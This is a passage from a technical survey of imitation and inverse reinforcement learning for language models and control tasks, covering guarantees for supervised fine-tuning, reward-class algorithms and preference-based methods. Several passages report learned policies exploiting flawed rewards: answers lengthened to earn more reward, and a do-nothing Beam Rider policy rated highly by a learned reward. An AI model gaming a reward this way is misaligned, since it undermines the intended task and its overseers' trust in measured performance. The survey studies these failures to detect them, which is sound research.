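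| OVI | Expert labels, trial runs and a class that contains the expert's action values | A policy class that contains the expert's policy |
| DML-IL | Additive noise that fades within a known time and histories that reveal what the expert knew | Access to everything the expert observed |

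## Do these guarantees hold for language models trained on demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavior cloning for language models, so the guarantee for cloning applies if the model can represent the expert. Another guarantee assumes that the reward belongs to a limited class and doesn't require the model to copy the expert. But the algorithm that achieves this second guarantee is far too slow for a large model.

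### A whole answer as one action

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. It is unusually simple because each action adds its token to the end of the text, so the next state is never random. The reward usually depends only on the finished answer, for example on whether a proof is correct.

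Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the whole answer as a single action. The learner sees a prompt x, gives an answer y and earns a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1. This kind of one-step problem is a *contextual bandit*. If each answer is either right or wrong, a policy's value is its accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers is then apprenticeship learning, since the model never sees the reward but should do nearly as well as the expert on new prompts. It only needs to give one good answer per prompt, even if the wording differs from the expert's.

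### Limiting the experts or limiting the rewards

The usual analysis of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) assumes a finite class of policies, Π, that contains the expert's policy. If the expert is optimal, the policy in Π that makes the recorded answers most probable falls short of the expert by at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m after m demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ. But this assumption requires Π to capture how the expert writes. For math homework, Π would have to model how particular students word their solutions, even though only correctness matters.

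The alternative is to assume that the true reward belongs to a finite class R. Joshi and colleagues show that this is the weaker assumption when the expert is optimal.

Any method that works for small reward classes also works for small policy classes. For each policy in a small class Π, define a reward of 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for all others. This produces at most |Π| rewards. Since the expert is optimal, every answer it might give is a best answer under the true reward. An apprentice that scores at least 1 − ε under the reward built from the expert's policy therefore gives a best answer at least a 1 − ε fraction of the time, so it loses at most ε under the true reward.

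A reward class with only one member can correspond to an enormous policy class. Suppose that a single reward allows two correct answers to each of 100 prompts. An optimal expert can choose either answer to each prompt, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible experts, or about 10³⁰, even without counting those who choose at random.

This comparison depends on the expert being optimal. The rewards built from a flawed expert's policy would give full credit to its wrong answers.

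### Two rewards that defeat maximum likelihood

SFT's log-loss rule is also called *maximum likelihood*. Joshi and colleagues give an example where it fails with two answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Only 0 is ever correct under the strict reward, while both answers are always correct under the lenient one. The strict reward is the true one, so an optimal expert always answers 0.

Maximum likelihood selects a policy from a class, and the natural class is every policy that is optimal under at least one of the two rewards. Every policy is optimal under the lenient reward, so this class includes one that answers 0 to every prompt in the demonstrations and 1 to every other prompt. That policy gives each recorded answer a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely prompts, its accuracy is at most 1%.

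The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer it. An apprentice that compares the two rewards can identify the right answer without any demonstrations, because 0 is correct under both.

A smaller policy class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is one prompt and two possible rewards, with 100 correct answers under the first reward and 101 under the second. Only one answer is correct under both. The class has one policy for each reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers correct under that reward. The second reward is the true one, and the expert always gives the shared answer. The first policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and the second with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the first policy however many demonstrations there are. That policy is right only when it gives the shared answer, so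 its accuracy is 1%.

A real model would probably do better on the first example, because after seeing the answer 0 a thousand times, it would likely answer 0 to new prompts too. The examples show that a small reward class alone doesn't justify maximum likelihood. Any success must come from something else, such as what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Zero, keep or double

Joshi and colleagues' own algorithm goes through the demonstrations one at a time. It answers each prompt before receiving the expert's answer, and it is never told whether its own answer was correct. In the simplest version, every answer is either right or wrong and the expert is always right.

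Majority rule, an obvious approach, can be very slow to learn. It discards each reward under which some expert answer was wrong, then gives the answer that is correct under the most remaining rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards, and for each new prompt, answer A is correct under every remaining reward except the true one. The expert's answer, B, is correct under the true reward and all but two of the others. The rule picks A because it is correct under one more reward than B, and the expert's demonstration then eliminates only two rewards. The rule therefore makes 499 mistakes in a row.

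The improved algorithm gives every reward a weight of 1 at the start and does the following for each prompt:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rewards under which it is correct, and give the answer with the largest total.
2. Look at the expert's answer.
3. Set a reward's weight to zero if the expert's answer is wrong under it.
4. Double a reward's weight if the expert's answer is right under it and the algorithm's own answer is wrong.
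5. Keep all other weights as they are.

Step 4 works even though the algorithm doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, because whenever it makes a mistake, the true reward is among those whose weights double. In the example with 1,000 rewards, the true reward has a weight of 4 after two mistakes, and B wins every vote from then on.

The algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. To prove this, we first show that the total weight never increases. For a given prompt, let a be the total weight of the rewards under which only the algorithm's answer is right, b the total for those under which only the expert's is right, and c the total for those under which both are right. The algorithm chose its answer because a + c ≥ b + c, so a ≥ b. The update removes at least a and adds b, so the total never exceeds its starting value of |R|.

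The true reward's weight never drops to zero, because the expert is always right under that reward. The weight doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M. A single weight cannot exceed the total, so 2^M ≤ |R|, which gives M ≤ log₂|R|.

With 1,000 rewards, the algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million it makes at most 19. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. If the algorithm may offer k answers and only one has to be right, a version that multiplies weights by k + 1 instead of 2 lowers the limit to the base-(k + 1) logarithm of |R|. With three answers per prompt and 1,000 rewards, it makes at most 4 mistakes.

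### From a mistake limit to a guarantee

The limit on mistakes covers only the prompts in the demonstrations. To answer new prompts, the apprentice saves the policy it used at each of the m steps and picks one of them at random for each prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall against an optimal expert is then at most

(16 log₂|R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m

With 1,000 rewards and δ = 0.05, about 2,200 demonstrations are enough to keep the shortfall below 0.1.

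If the expert makes mistakes, setting weights to zero is dangerous, because one wrong answer could eliminate the true reward. The general version therefore adjusts the weights more gently. It multiplies each weight by

(1 + η)^u · (1 − η)^v

Here u is how far the apprentice's answer falls short of the best possible answer under that reward, v is the same for the expert's answer, and η is a step size. The engineer has to choose an upper limit Δ on the expert's average shortfall from optimal, since the right step size depends on it. The error is then of order

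√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

For the same 1,000 rewards and target of 0.1, Joshi and colleagues' full formula gives about 6,400 demonstrations if the expert is within 0.01 of optimal. If the engineer assumes nothing about the expert and sets Δ = 1, the formula gives about 270,000.

The method closely resembles Syed and Schapire's game between an apprentice and an opponent who chooses the reward. One translates into the other if each candidate reward gets its own feature, equal to the reward itself, so that choosing a reward means putting all the weight on one feature. Both algorithms find the best policy for a weighted combination of rewards, then increase the weights of the rewards under which that policy did badly. Syed and Schapire's version uses all the demonstrations in every round, while the newer one goes through them once. Joshi and colleagues believe the older analysis would give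 a bound of order log|R|/ε² for this problem, while theirs improves this to log|R|/ε when the expert is optimal.

### Why the algorithm doesn't scale

A straightforward implementation stores one weight for every candidate reward. A reward function with ten adjustable parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁹⁶. The algorithm would make at most 320 mistakes, but it would have to store more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real reward models have millions or billions of parameters. Finding the answer with the largest total weight is also hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

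The bound also requires an impractical number of demonstrations. With a billion parameters, log₂|R| is 32 billion, and the formula for an optimal expert requires about five trillion demonstrations for ε = 0.1. The same calculation for SFT with a policy of that size gives more than a trillion, although SFT works with far fewer in practice.

Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical. They leave open which reward class to choose, how to use the model's earlier training, and when such a method would beat SFT.

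### When the student can represent the expert

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the guarantee for copying on real language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* To make sure the student could represent the expert, they created both from the same base model. They produced the expert by training the base model with reinforcement learning on whether its answers were correct. They then produced the student by training a fresh copy of the base model on the expert's answers.

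They did this for Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math, using models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each case, SFT matched the expert's accuracy.

They also tried *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probability that the expert would have given to each one. Like DAgger, it gives the student feedback on its own behavior. It was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' result that longer tasks need not put cloning at a disadvantage when the policy class contains the expert.

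The results were much worse when the expert came from a source other than the students' base model. On Countdown, the students learned from ready-made solutions, and on GSM8K they learned from a far larger DeepSeek model with accuracy above 95%. SFT fell well short of the expert and did more damage to the model's other abilities. During GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 when the expert came from the same base model.

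However, an expert from the same base model as the student is especially easy to copy. The student can represent the expert and also starts close to it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

### When the student cannot represent the expert

Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from recordings alone can then be very slow, even for a one-step task. In their construction, each prompt has three possible answers, two of them correct. The expert might give an elegant correct answer 99% of the time and a plodding correct answer 1% of the time. The student can't produce the elegant answer, so it has to choose between the plodding one and the wrong one. It can learn which of these is correct only from demonstrations where the expert gives the plodding answer. After 100 demonstrations on one prompt, there is still a 37% chance that the expert has never given it.

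In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student policy gives to an answer and the probability that the expert gives to it. Here C is 100. Zhang and colleagues construct problems on which any method that learns from N recorded answers has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times

min(1, C log|Π| / N)

Both the expert and the best student policy score perfectly on these problems, so the student falls short only because it lacks information. A student that can query the expert avoids this by proposing both of its possible answers and learning that the expert gives one of them 1% of the time and never gives the other.

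Querying the expert doesn't always help, though. In another of their examples, an answer is a point on a plane, and it is correct if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The horizontal coordinate, like a writer's style, doesn't affect the reward. The expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

| Student's restriction | Center closest to the expert's | Accuracy |
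|---|---|---|
| Horizontal center fixed at 0 | (0, 2) | 0.977 |
| Both coordinates of the center equal | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The student with equal coordinates could also reach 0.977 by moving its center to (2, 2), but that point is farther from the expert, so on-policy distillation selects (0, 0). SFT with unlimited data would select the same point, since both methods minimize the distance between the centers here. This student fails because it can imitate the expert's style only by losing some of the expert's accuracy.

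### Different answers, similar scores

A student can also differ greatly from the expert and still score well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large model, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. Each model wrote 840 answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Measure | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 30.0% |
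| Use of "wait" | 29.1% |
| Use of "thus" | 24.9% |
| Use of "maybe" | 23.3% |
| Accuracy | 5.5% |

The length figure is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Many analyses of imitation use this distance between the two models' full answers as an upper limit on the shortfall. That distance is at least as large as the distance between the answers' lengths, so the limit here would be at least 30%, although the actual gap was 5.5%.

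A guarantee that is useful for such a student has to consider the reward. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's score for an answer, such as the logarithm of its probability, into three parts:

score(x, y) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

The first part follows the true reward, h contains everything else that the expert favors, such as brevity, and b depends only on the prompt. Suppose the student's average score is within ε of the best it can achieve, and h raises the score of any such policy by at most δ more than it raises the score of the student's best policy. Then the student's value is within (ε + δ)/α of the best policy's value.

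This guarantee differs from the apprenticeship guarantee because it compares the student with the best policy the student can represent, rather than with the expert. If that policy scores 10 points below the expert, a student that matches it will also score 10 points below the expert.

The choice of expert also matters. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student that initially averaged 25.0% on AIME. Its score rose to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the expert, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size. Their estimate of (ε + δ)/α was also much smaller for Skywork, as the theorem would suggest. But calculating the estimate required knowing which answers were correct, so it can't guide the choice of expert when the reward is unknown.

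### A reward built from named features

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only trains the model to reproduce the text of the demonstrations. Other methods infer a reward from the demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to train the model on its own answers.

One such method, PARED, comes from Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. It describes each answer by eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A classifier D then learns to tell the expert's answers from the student's, using the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is

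r(x, y) = log D(φ(x, y))

where φ(x, y) lists the features and D is the estimated probability that the answer came from the expert. As in GAIL, training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the student. But PARED's classifier is simple enough for a person to read its coefficients.

In the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A separate language model compared each trained student's answers with the original Qwen model's. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained student won, excluding ties.

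| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on SFT while using the same demonstrations. To check whether the demonstrations mattered, Wiliński and colleagues trained the SFT model directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. This lowered its win rate to 73.8%. With a Gemma model as the student, however, training directly on the ratings did better than PARED, with a win rate of 75.9% against 61.8%.

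The classifier needs regular updates during training. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after the first fit, the student earned more reward by writing longer answers. Average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. With regular updates, length stayed near 648 tokens.

PARED has no proved guarantee relative to the expert, but one would follow if the student matched the expert's averages for all the features, their squares and their products. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, the student would then have the expert's value under any reward that is a weighted sum of those quantities. For this type of classifier, guessing at random is optimal exactly when these averages match.

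The trained students didn't get that far. When training started from the original Qwen model, the classifier's chance of scoring a random expert answer above a random student answer fell from 83% to 68%, where 50% means it can't tell them apart. In the runs that started from SFT, the overall distance between the two sets of features grew, although these students had the higher win rates. The win rates compare each student with its own starting point, so they don't measure how close it came to GPT-5.1.

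### A reward from the change in probabilities

A fine-tuned model can also supply the reward itself. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, compare the model after SFT with the pretrained model it started from:

r(x, y) = log [ p_SFT(y | x) / p_pretrained(y | x) ]

An answer that SFT made eight times as likely gets a reward of log 8, or about 2.1, while an answer whose probability didn't change gets 0. The method, SRPPO, then trains the SFT model to increase this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward can be computed for any answer, so this stage can use new prompts without expert answers.

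They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, with 326,000 demonstrations for SFT and prompts from a different dataset for PPO. The scores are averages over tests of instruction following, math, graduate-level science and conversation.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.81 |
| SFT, two passes through the data | 29.96 |
| SFT, six passes | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 28.29 |
| SRPPO | 32.43 |

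SPIN is an earlier method that treats every expert answer as better than the student's own. The drop after six passes came mainly from math, where accuracy fell from 46% to 29%. More copying was therefore not a substitute for SRPPO's second stage.

SRPPO has no guarantee relative to the expert, and a simple case shows why such a guarantee would need further assumptions. Suppose the pretrained model gives two answers equally often, the expert gives the first 80% of the time, and SFT copies the expert perfectly. The rewards are then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the first answer and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the second. PPO penalizes moving away from a reference model. If the reference is the SFT model and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, one of the values used in the experiments, the best policy gives the first answer 98% of the time.

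Before this stage, the apprentice matched the expert exactly. Afterwards it does better than the expert if the first answer is the better one, and worse if the second is. The method therefore depends on SFT having moved the model in a good direction.

### A reward for every token

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a similar difference for each token:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

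Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and π_half is the same model halfway through SFT. The paper's method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, trains the SFT model to maximize the sum of these rewards over an answer.

They justify it by proving that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. A language model gives each possible next token a score Q(s, a) and turns the scores into probabilities. If V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)), then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Now define the reward for a token as Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding it. Then:

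log π(a | s) = reward + V(s′) − V(s)

The extra terms are potential shaping without discounting, so the log-probabilities of a trained model can serve as a reward that explains its behavior.

The same calculation produces a reward for any language model, including a bad one, so it doesn't show that SFT has found the true reward. Maximizing log π_SFT plus an equally weighted entropy bonus leads back to the SFT model, so this reward cannot improve the model by itself.

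Without the entropy bonus, log-probabilities also favor short answers, because each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding tokens never raises the total. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities largely removes this bias and rewards what the model learned in the second half of training. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, leaving out the subtraction reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's win rate against SFT from 60.6% to 49.8%.

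Li and colleagues trained four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged each result against the SFT version of the same model, and ties counted as half a win. Arena-Hard contains more difficult prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
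| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% |

SRPPO, which gives the total reward only at the end of each answer, was less effective. On Mistral-7B, it won between 46.6% and 49.8% of the comparisons, slightly worse than SFT. Rewards for individual tokens can show where an answer goes wrong. When the researchers changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2 in one wage calculation, the wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards changed little.

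The paper does prove a bound on improvement. If training raises the total of the extracted reward by m, the true value rises by at least

m − 2H‖r_true − r‖∞

where H is the maximum number of tokens and the last factor is the largest error in the extracted reward for any token. For answers of up to 500 tokens, an error of only 0.01 per token means that m must exceed 10 before the bound promises any improvement. An apprentice that never sees the true reward can't measure this error. The bound also compares the new policy with the one before it, so it yields a guarantee relative to the expert only if SFT already had one.

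## What do preference comparisons add to demonstrations?

Preference comparisons can help the apprentice match an optimal expert sooner. If the expert is flawed, they can show the apprentice how to do better than the expert, which demonstrations alone rarely reveal.

### One comparison in the driving example

Without comparisons, the best mix of Fast and Careful beats the expert by 0.077 under every allowed weighting. Suppose a judge who knows what the passenger wants now watches two recorded runs. The first scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety, the second scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the judge prefers the first. If w is the weight on speed, then

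0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

so w must exceed 0.6. Fast's value is 0.2 + 0.7w, which is now above 0.62, while the expert's value is 0.5 for every w. An apprentice that always chooses Fast therefore beats the expert by at least 0.12.

The opposite answer to the comparison would have left the guarantee at 0.077. Fast and Careful are equally good when w is 7/13 (about 0.54), and at that weighting no mix of them beats the expert by more than 0.077. A comparison improves the guarantee only if its answer rules out that weighting, so the choice of runs to compare matters.

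Real judges also make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge prefers the first run with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 − w)), which is 55% when w is 0.8, so a single answer can't rule out any value of w. If every w between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, a preference for the first run raises the probability that w exceeds 0.6 from 40% to 46%. If the judge were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, the same answer would raise it to 83%.

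Repeating the question helps if the judge's errors are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 judgments of this pair are enough for the majority to be right with 95% probability when w is 0.8. But a judge who can't see how close the car came to a pedestrian will make the same mistake every time, and more answers will only make the apprentice more confident in the wrong weights.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

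Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used comparisons to learn from experts who all performed poorly. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), starts from a few demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best:

1. Pick two demonstrations and cut a short clip from each.
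2. Adjust a neural network, which gives every state a reward, so that the clip from the better demonstration is more likely to win under the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Repeat this for thousands of pairs of clips.
4. Train a policy on the finished reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods look for a reward under which the expert seems nearly optimal, so a poor expert leads to a misleading reward. T-REX's reward only has to score better demonstrations above worse ones, and it can give even higher scores to behavior that is better than the best demonstration. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Training on clips from the demonstrations gives the network far more data than a dozen full demonstrations would, but some of the labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain bad moments.

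Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with the score hidden, giving it 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored nothing in Hero, and in Pong the reward it learned favored long games over winning ones. In Q*bert it learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown.

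These rankings came from the true scores. When online workers ranked the demonstrations instead, their labels were right for 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

### When a learned reward is good enough

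T-REX came without a theorem. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for beating the expert with a learned reward. The learned reward must be a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Let e be its largest error in any state, and let d be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the apprentice and the truly best policy. The apprentice beats the average demonstration if

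V(best policy) − V(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on how far the apprentice can fall short of the best policy. If the demonstrations fall short by more than that, the apprentice must be better than the demonstrations. With γ = 0.9, d = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the demonstrations must be more than 0.3 below the best policy. An optimal expert can never satisfy the condition, because no policy is better than an optimal one.

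The apprentice can't check this condition, because both sides depend on the true reward. Comparisons aren't part of the condition, but they serve to make e smaller by ruling out wrong rewards, as the judge's answer ruled out every w below 0.6. Under simplifying assumptions, Brown and colleagues show that each random, correct comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons leave less than 1%. When there are many features, that can still leave a wide range for each weight. With 64 weights, a region with 1% of the original volume can be 93% as wide as the original in every direction.

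The same paper introduces D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which needs no judge. It clones the expert, runs the clone with increasing numbers of random actions, ranks the less noisy runs above the noisier ones and passes the ranking to T-REX. The method assumes that more noise makes the clone worse. In the tasks Brown and colleagues tested, performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

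The table shows the best demonstration's score and the apprentice's average score in each game. The two methods used different demonstrations. Both papers report the best of three training runs, but an apprentice could not identify that run without the true score.

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
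| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration in two simulated robot tasks, for a total of eight successes in nine tasks. However, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that noise may not steadily reduce performance in more complex tasks. It also warns that both methods train a policy on a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states the demonstrations never reached.

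An automatic ranking also can't distinguish an expert's skills from their bad habits. If a driver always brakes too late, the noisier runs contain less late braking, so D-REX may learn to reward braking late, which a human judge could correct.

### How confident can the apprentice be?

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward, with no indication of how wrong it might be. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards. Bayesian IRL does this from demonstrations, but it has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor for one Atari game.

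Bayesian REX scores each candidate reward only by how well it explains the comparisons. It first trains a neural network to describe each game screen with 64 features, partly through tasks that need no reward, such as predicting the next screen. It then adds up the features along each demonstration once. To test a candidate reward, it only multiplies these totals by the candidate's weights. With 66 comparisons, it sampled 100,000 rewards on a laptop in about five minutes.

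Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In small gridworlds, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is also practical, Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked, while Bayesian IRL did much better when it had more than five optimal, unranked demonstrations.

The 5th percentile of a policy's values under the sampled rewards also gives a 95% lower limit on its value. This works like Brown and Niekum's limit on the loss, but doesn't require finding the optimal policy for each reward. The same calculation, applied to the difference between a policy's value and that of the demonstrations, would give a probabilistic form of the apprenticeship guarantee.

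Brown and colleagues used the limit to look for policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the game timed out. Its average predicted value was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that played well. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the other policy, so they could detect the problem from the limit.

The limit was less reliable in Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball. Brown and colleagues then added two more runs to the ranking. They placed one by the apprentice above all the demonstrations and one by the do-nothing policy below them.

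| Breakout policy | True score | 5th percentile before | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained, weakest | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Partly trained, strongest | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Apprentice | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the do-nothing policy ranked above the apprentice by this limit. The demonstrations had scored at most 32 and never reached the upper bricks, so they didn't rule out the possibility that hitting those bricks was bad. Two well-chosen comparisons corrected the order. However, someone has to notice which runs need judging, and the 95% figure still depends on the features, the prior and the model of the judge.

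### Using comparisons to catch up with an optimal expert

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Maël Macuglia, Paul Friedrich and Giorgia Ramponi, analyzes the other use of comparisons, where the expert is already optimal. The algorithm, BRIDGE, starts from n demonstrations:

1. Clone the expert by minimizing log-loss, and estimate the transition probabilities from the same recordings.
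2. Keep only the policies whose runs are similar enough to the clone's. These form a *confidence ball* around the clone.
3. In each round, consider the policies in the ball that could still be the best, and choose the two whose comparison seems most informative.
4. Generate a run from each, ask the expert which is better, and update the reward weights and the model of the environment.

Similarity here means a small *Hellinger distance*. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under two policies, the square of this distance is 1 − Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ)), summed over all trajectories. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. If two drivers differ only in that one always takes the left lane and the other takes it on 90% of trips, the distance is about 0.23.

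The radius of the ball shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the ball contains the expert's policy with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ball leaves the apprentice less to learn from comparisons. It also makes mistakes during learning less serious, because every policy in the ball has feature expectations close to the expert's.

The theorem limits the regret against the optimal policy, which is the total value lost over T rounds, averaging the two policies in each round. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the regret is at most

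√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert takes a particular action in a particular state at a given step. For 100 rounds, the first term is about 8.3 with 100 demonstrations and 1.0 with 10,000. If γ_min is 0.01, the second term falls from 10 to 1. If the expert does something on only one run in 1,000, these figures are at least 32 and 3.2, so rare behavior can make the bound much larger.

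The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains the expert's policy. Because the expert is optimal, the theorem guarantees faster learning but not a policy better than the expert's.

Cloning may already be enough in this setting. By Foster and colleagues' theorem, a clone of a deterministic expert trained on n demonstrations loses on the order of 1/n per round, or T/n over T rounds. Without constants, that is 1 for 100 rounds and 100 demonstrations, compared with 8.3 for BRIDGE. BRIDGE's first term grows more slowly with T, but with 100 demonstrations it falls below cloning's T/n only after about 65,000 rounds. The missing constants could change these figures considerably, so they don't show that comparisons are useless. However, BRIDGE's theorem doesn't prove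 that comparisons beat cloning over short periods.

If the expert is flawed, the ball around the expert's feature expectations can exclude better policies. In the driving example, Fast is at distance 0.5 from the expert, so a search limited to distance 0.2 would miss it, even after the judge's answer had made it the best choice.

### How BRIDGE performed

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on a five-state problem with 2 demonstrations, a 4 by 4 gridworld with 10, and two simulated robots with 20 and 30. In each task, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both cloning alone and a method that used comparisons without the ball. In the robot tasks, the simulated judge always preferred the run with the higher true reward, and the candidate policies were noisy variants of the clone.

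They also measured what share of the gridworld policies remained in the ball and how that share changed when some of the expert's recorded actions were random.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

When the expert was perfect, 100 times as many demonstrations reduced the set to about a twelfth of its size. When 20% of the expert's actions were random, the ball excluded almost nothing, so the demonstrations saved little effort but also did little harm. A consistent mistake could be worse, because the clone would learn it and the ball could shrink around a policy that repeats it.

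The radius in these experiments must have been much smaller than the one in the theorem. For this gridworld, with ten steps, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives a radius above 30. No two policies can be more than 1 apart, so a ball of that size contains every policy. A smaller radius makes BRIDGE practical, but the proof that the ball contains the expert's policy no longer applies. In one of the robot tasks, Macuglia and colleagues found that reducing the radius improved performance until the ball excluded the good policies and regret rose.

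### Turning takeovers into comparisons

When a person supervising a robot takes control because it is about to fail, the takeover is also a comparison, since it implies that the person's action is better than the robot's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies this comparison to predicted future states. Its interface shows the person where a car will be over the next second if it continues as it is. If the person takes over, the method records that their action is better than the car's, both in the current state and in the next L predicted states. The policy learns from these comparisons and from copying the person's actions.

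The predicted states matter because an early takeover keeps the car out of danger, so the recordings contain few dangerous states to learn from. But a correction that is right now may be wrong a few steps later. In the driving tests, L = 4 worked best.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound relative to the person. If the person's action values and the two policies' log-probabilities vary only within fixed limits, and the comparison loss uses a small enough scale factor, the apprentice's shortfall is of order

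√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how much worse the apprentice fits the comparisons than the person's own policy would. δ_pref reflects how far the recorded comparisons differ from those the person would make in the predicted states. δ_dist is the distance between the states in the comparisons and those the apprentice visits. A larger L usually reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. The result resembles an apprenticeship guarantee, but the apprentice can't measure δ_pref without asking the person about each predicted state.

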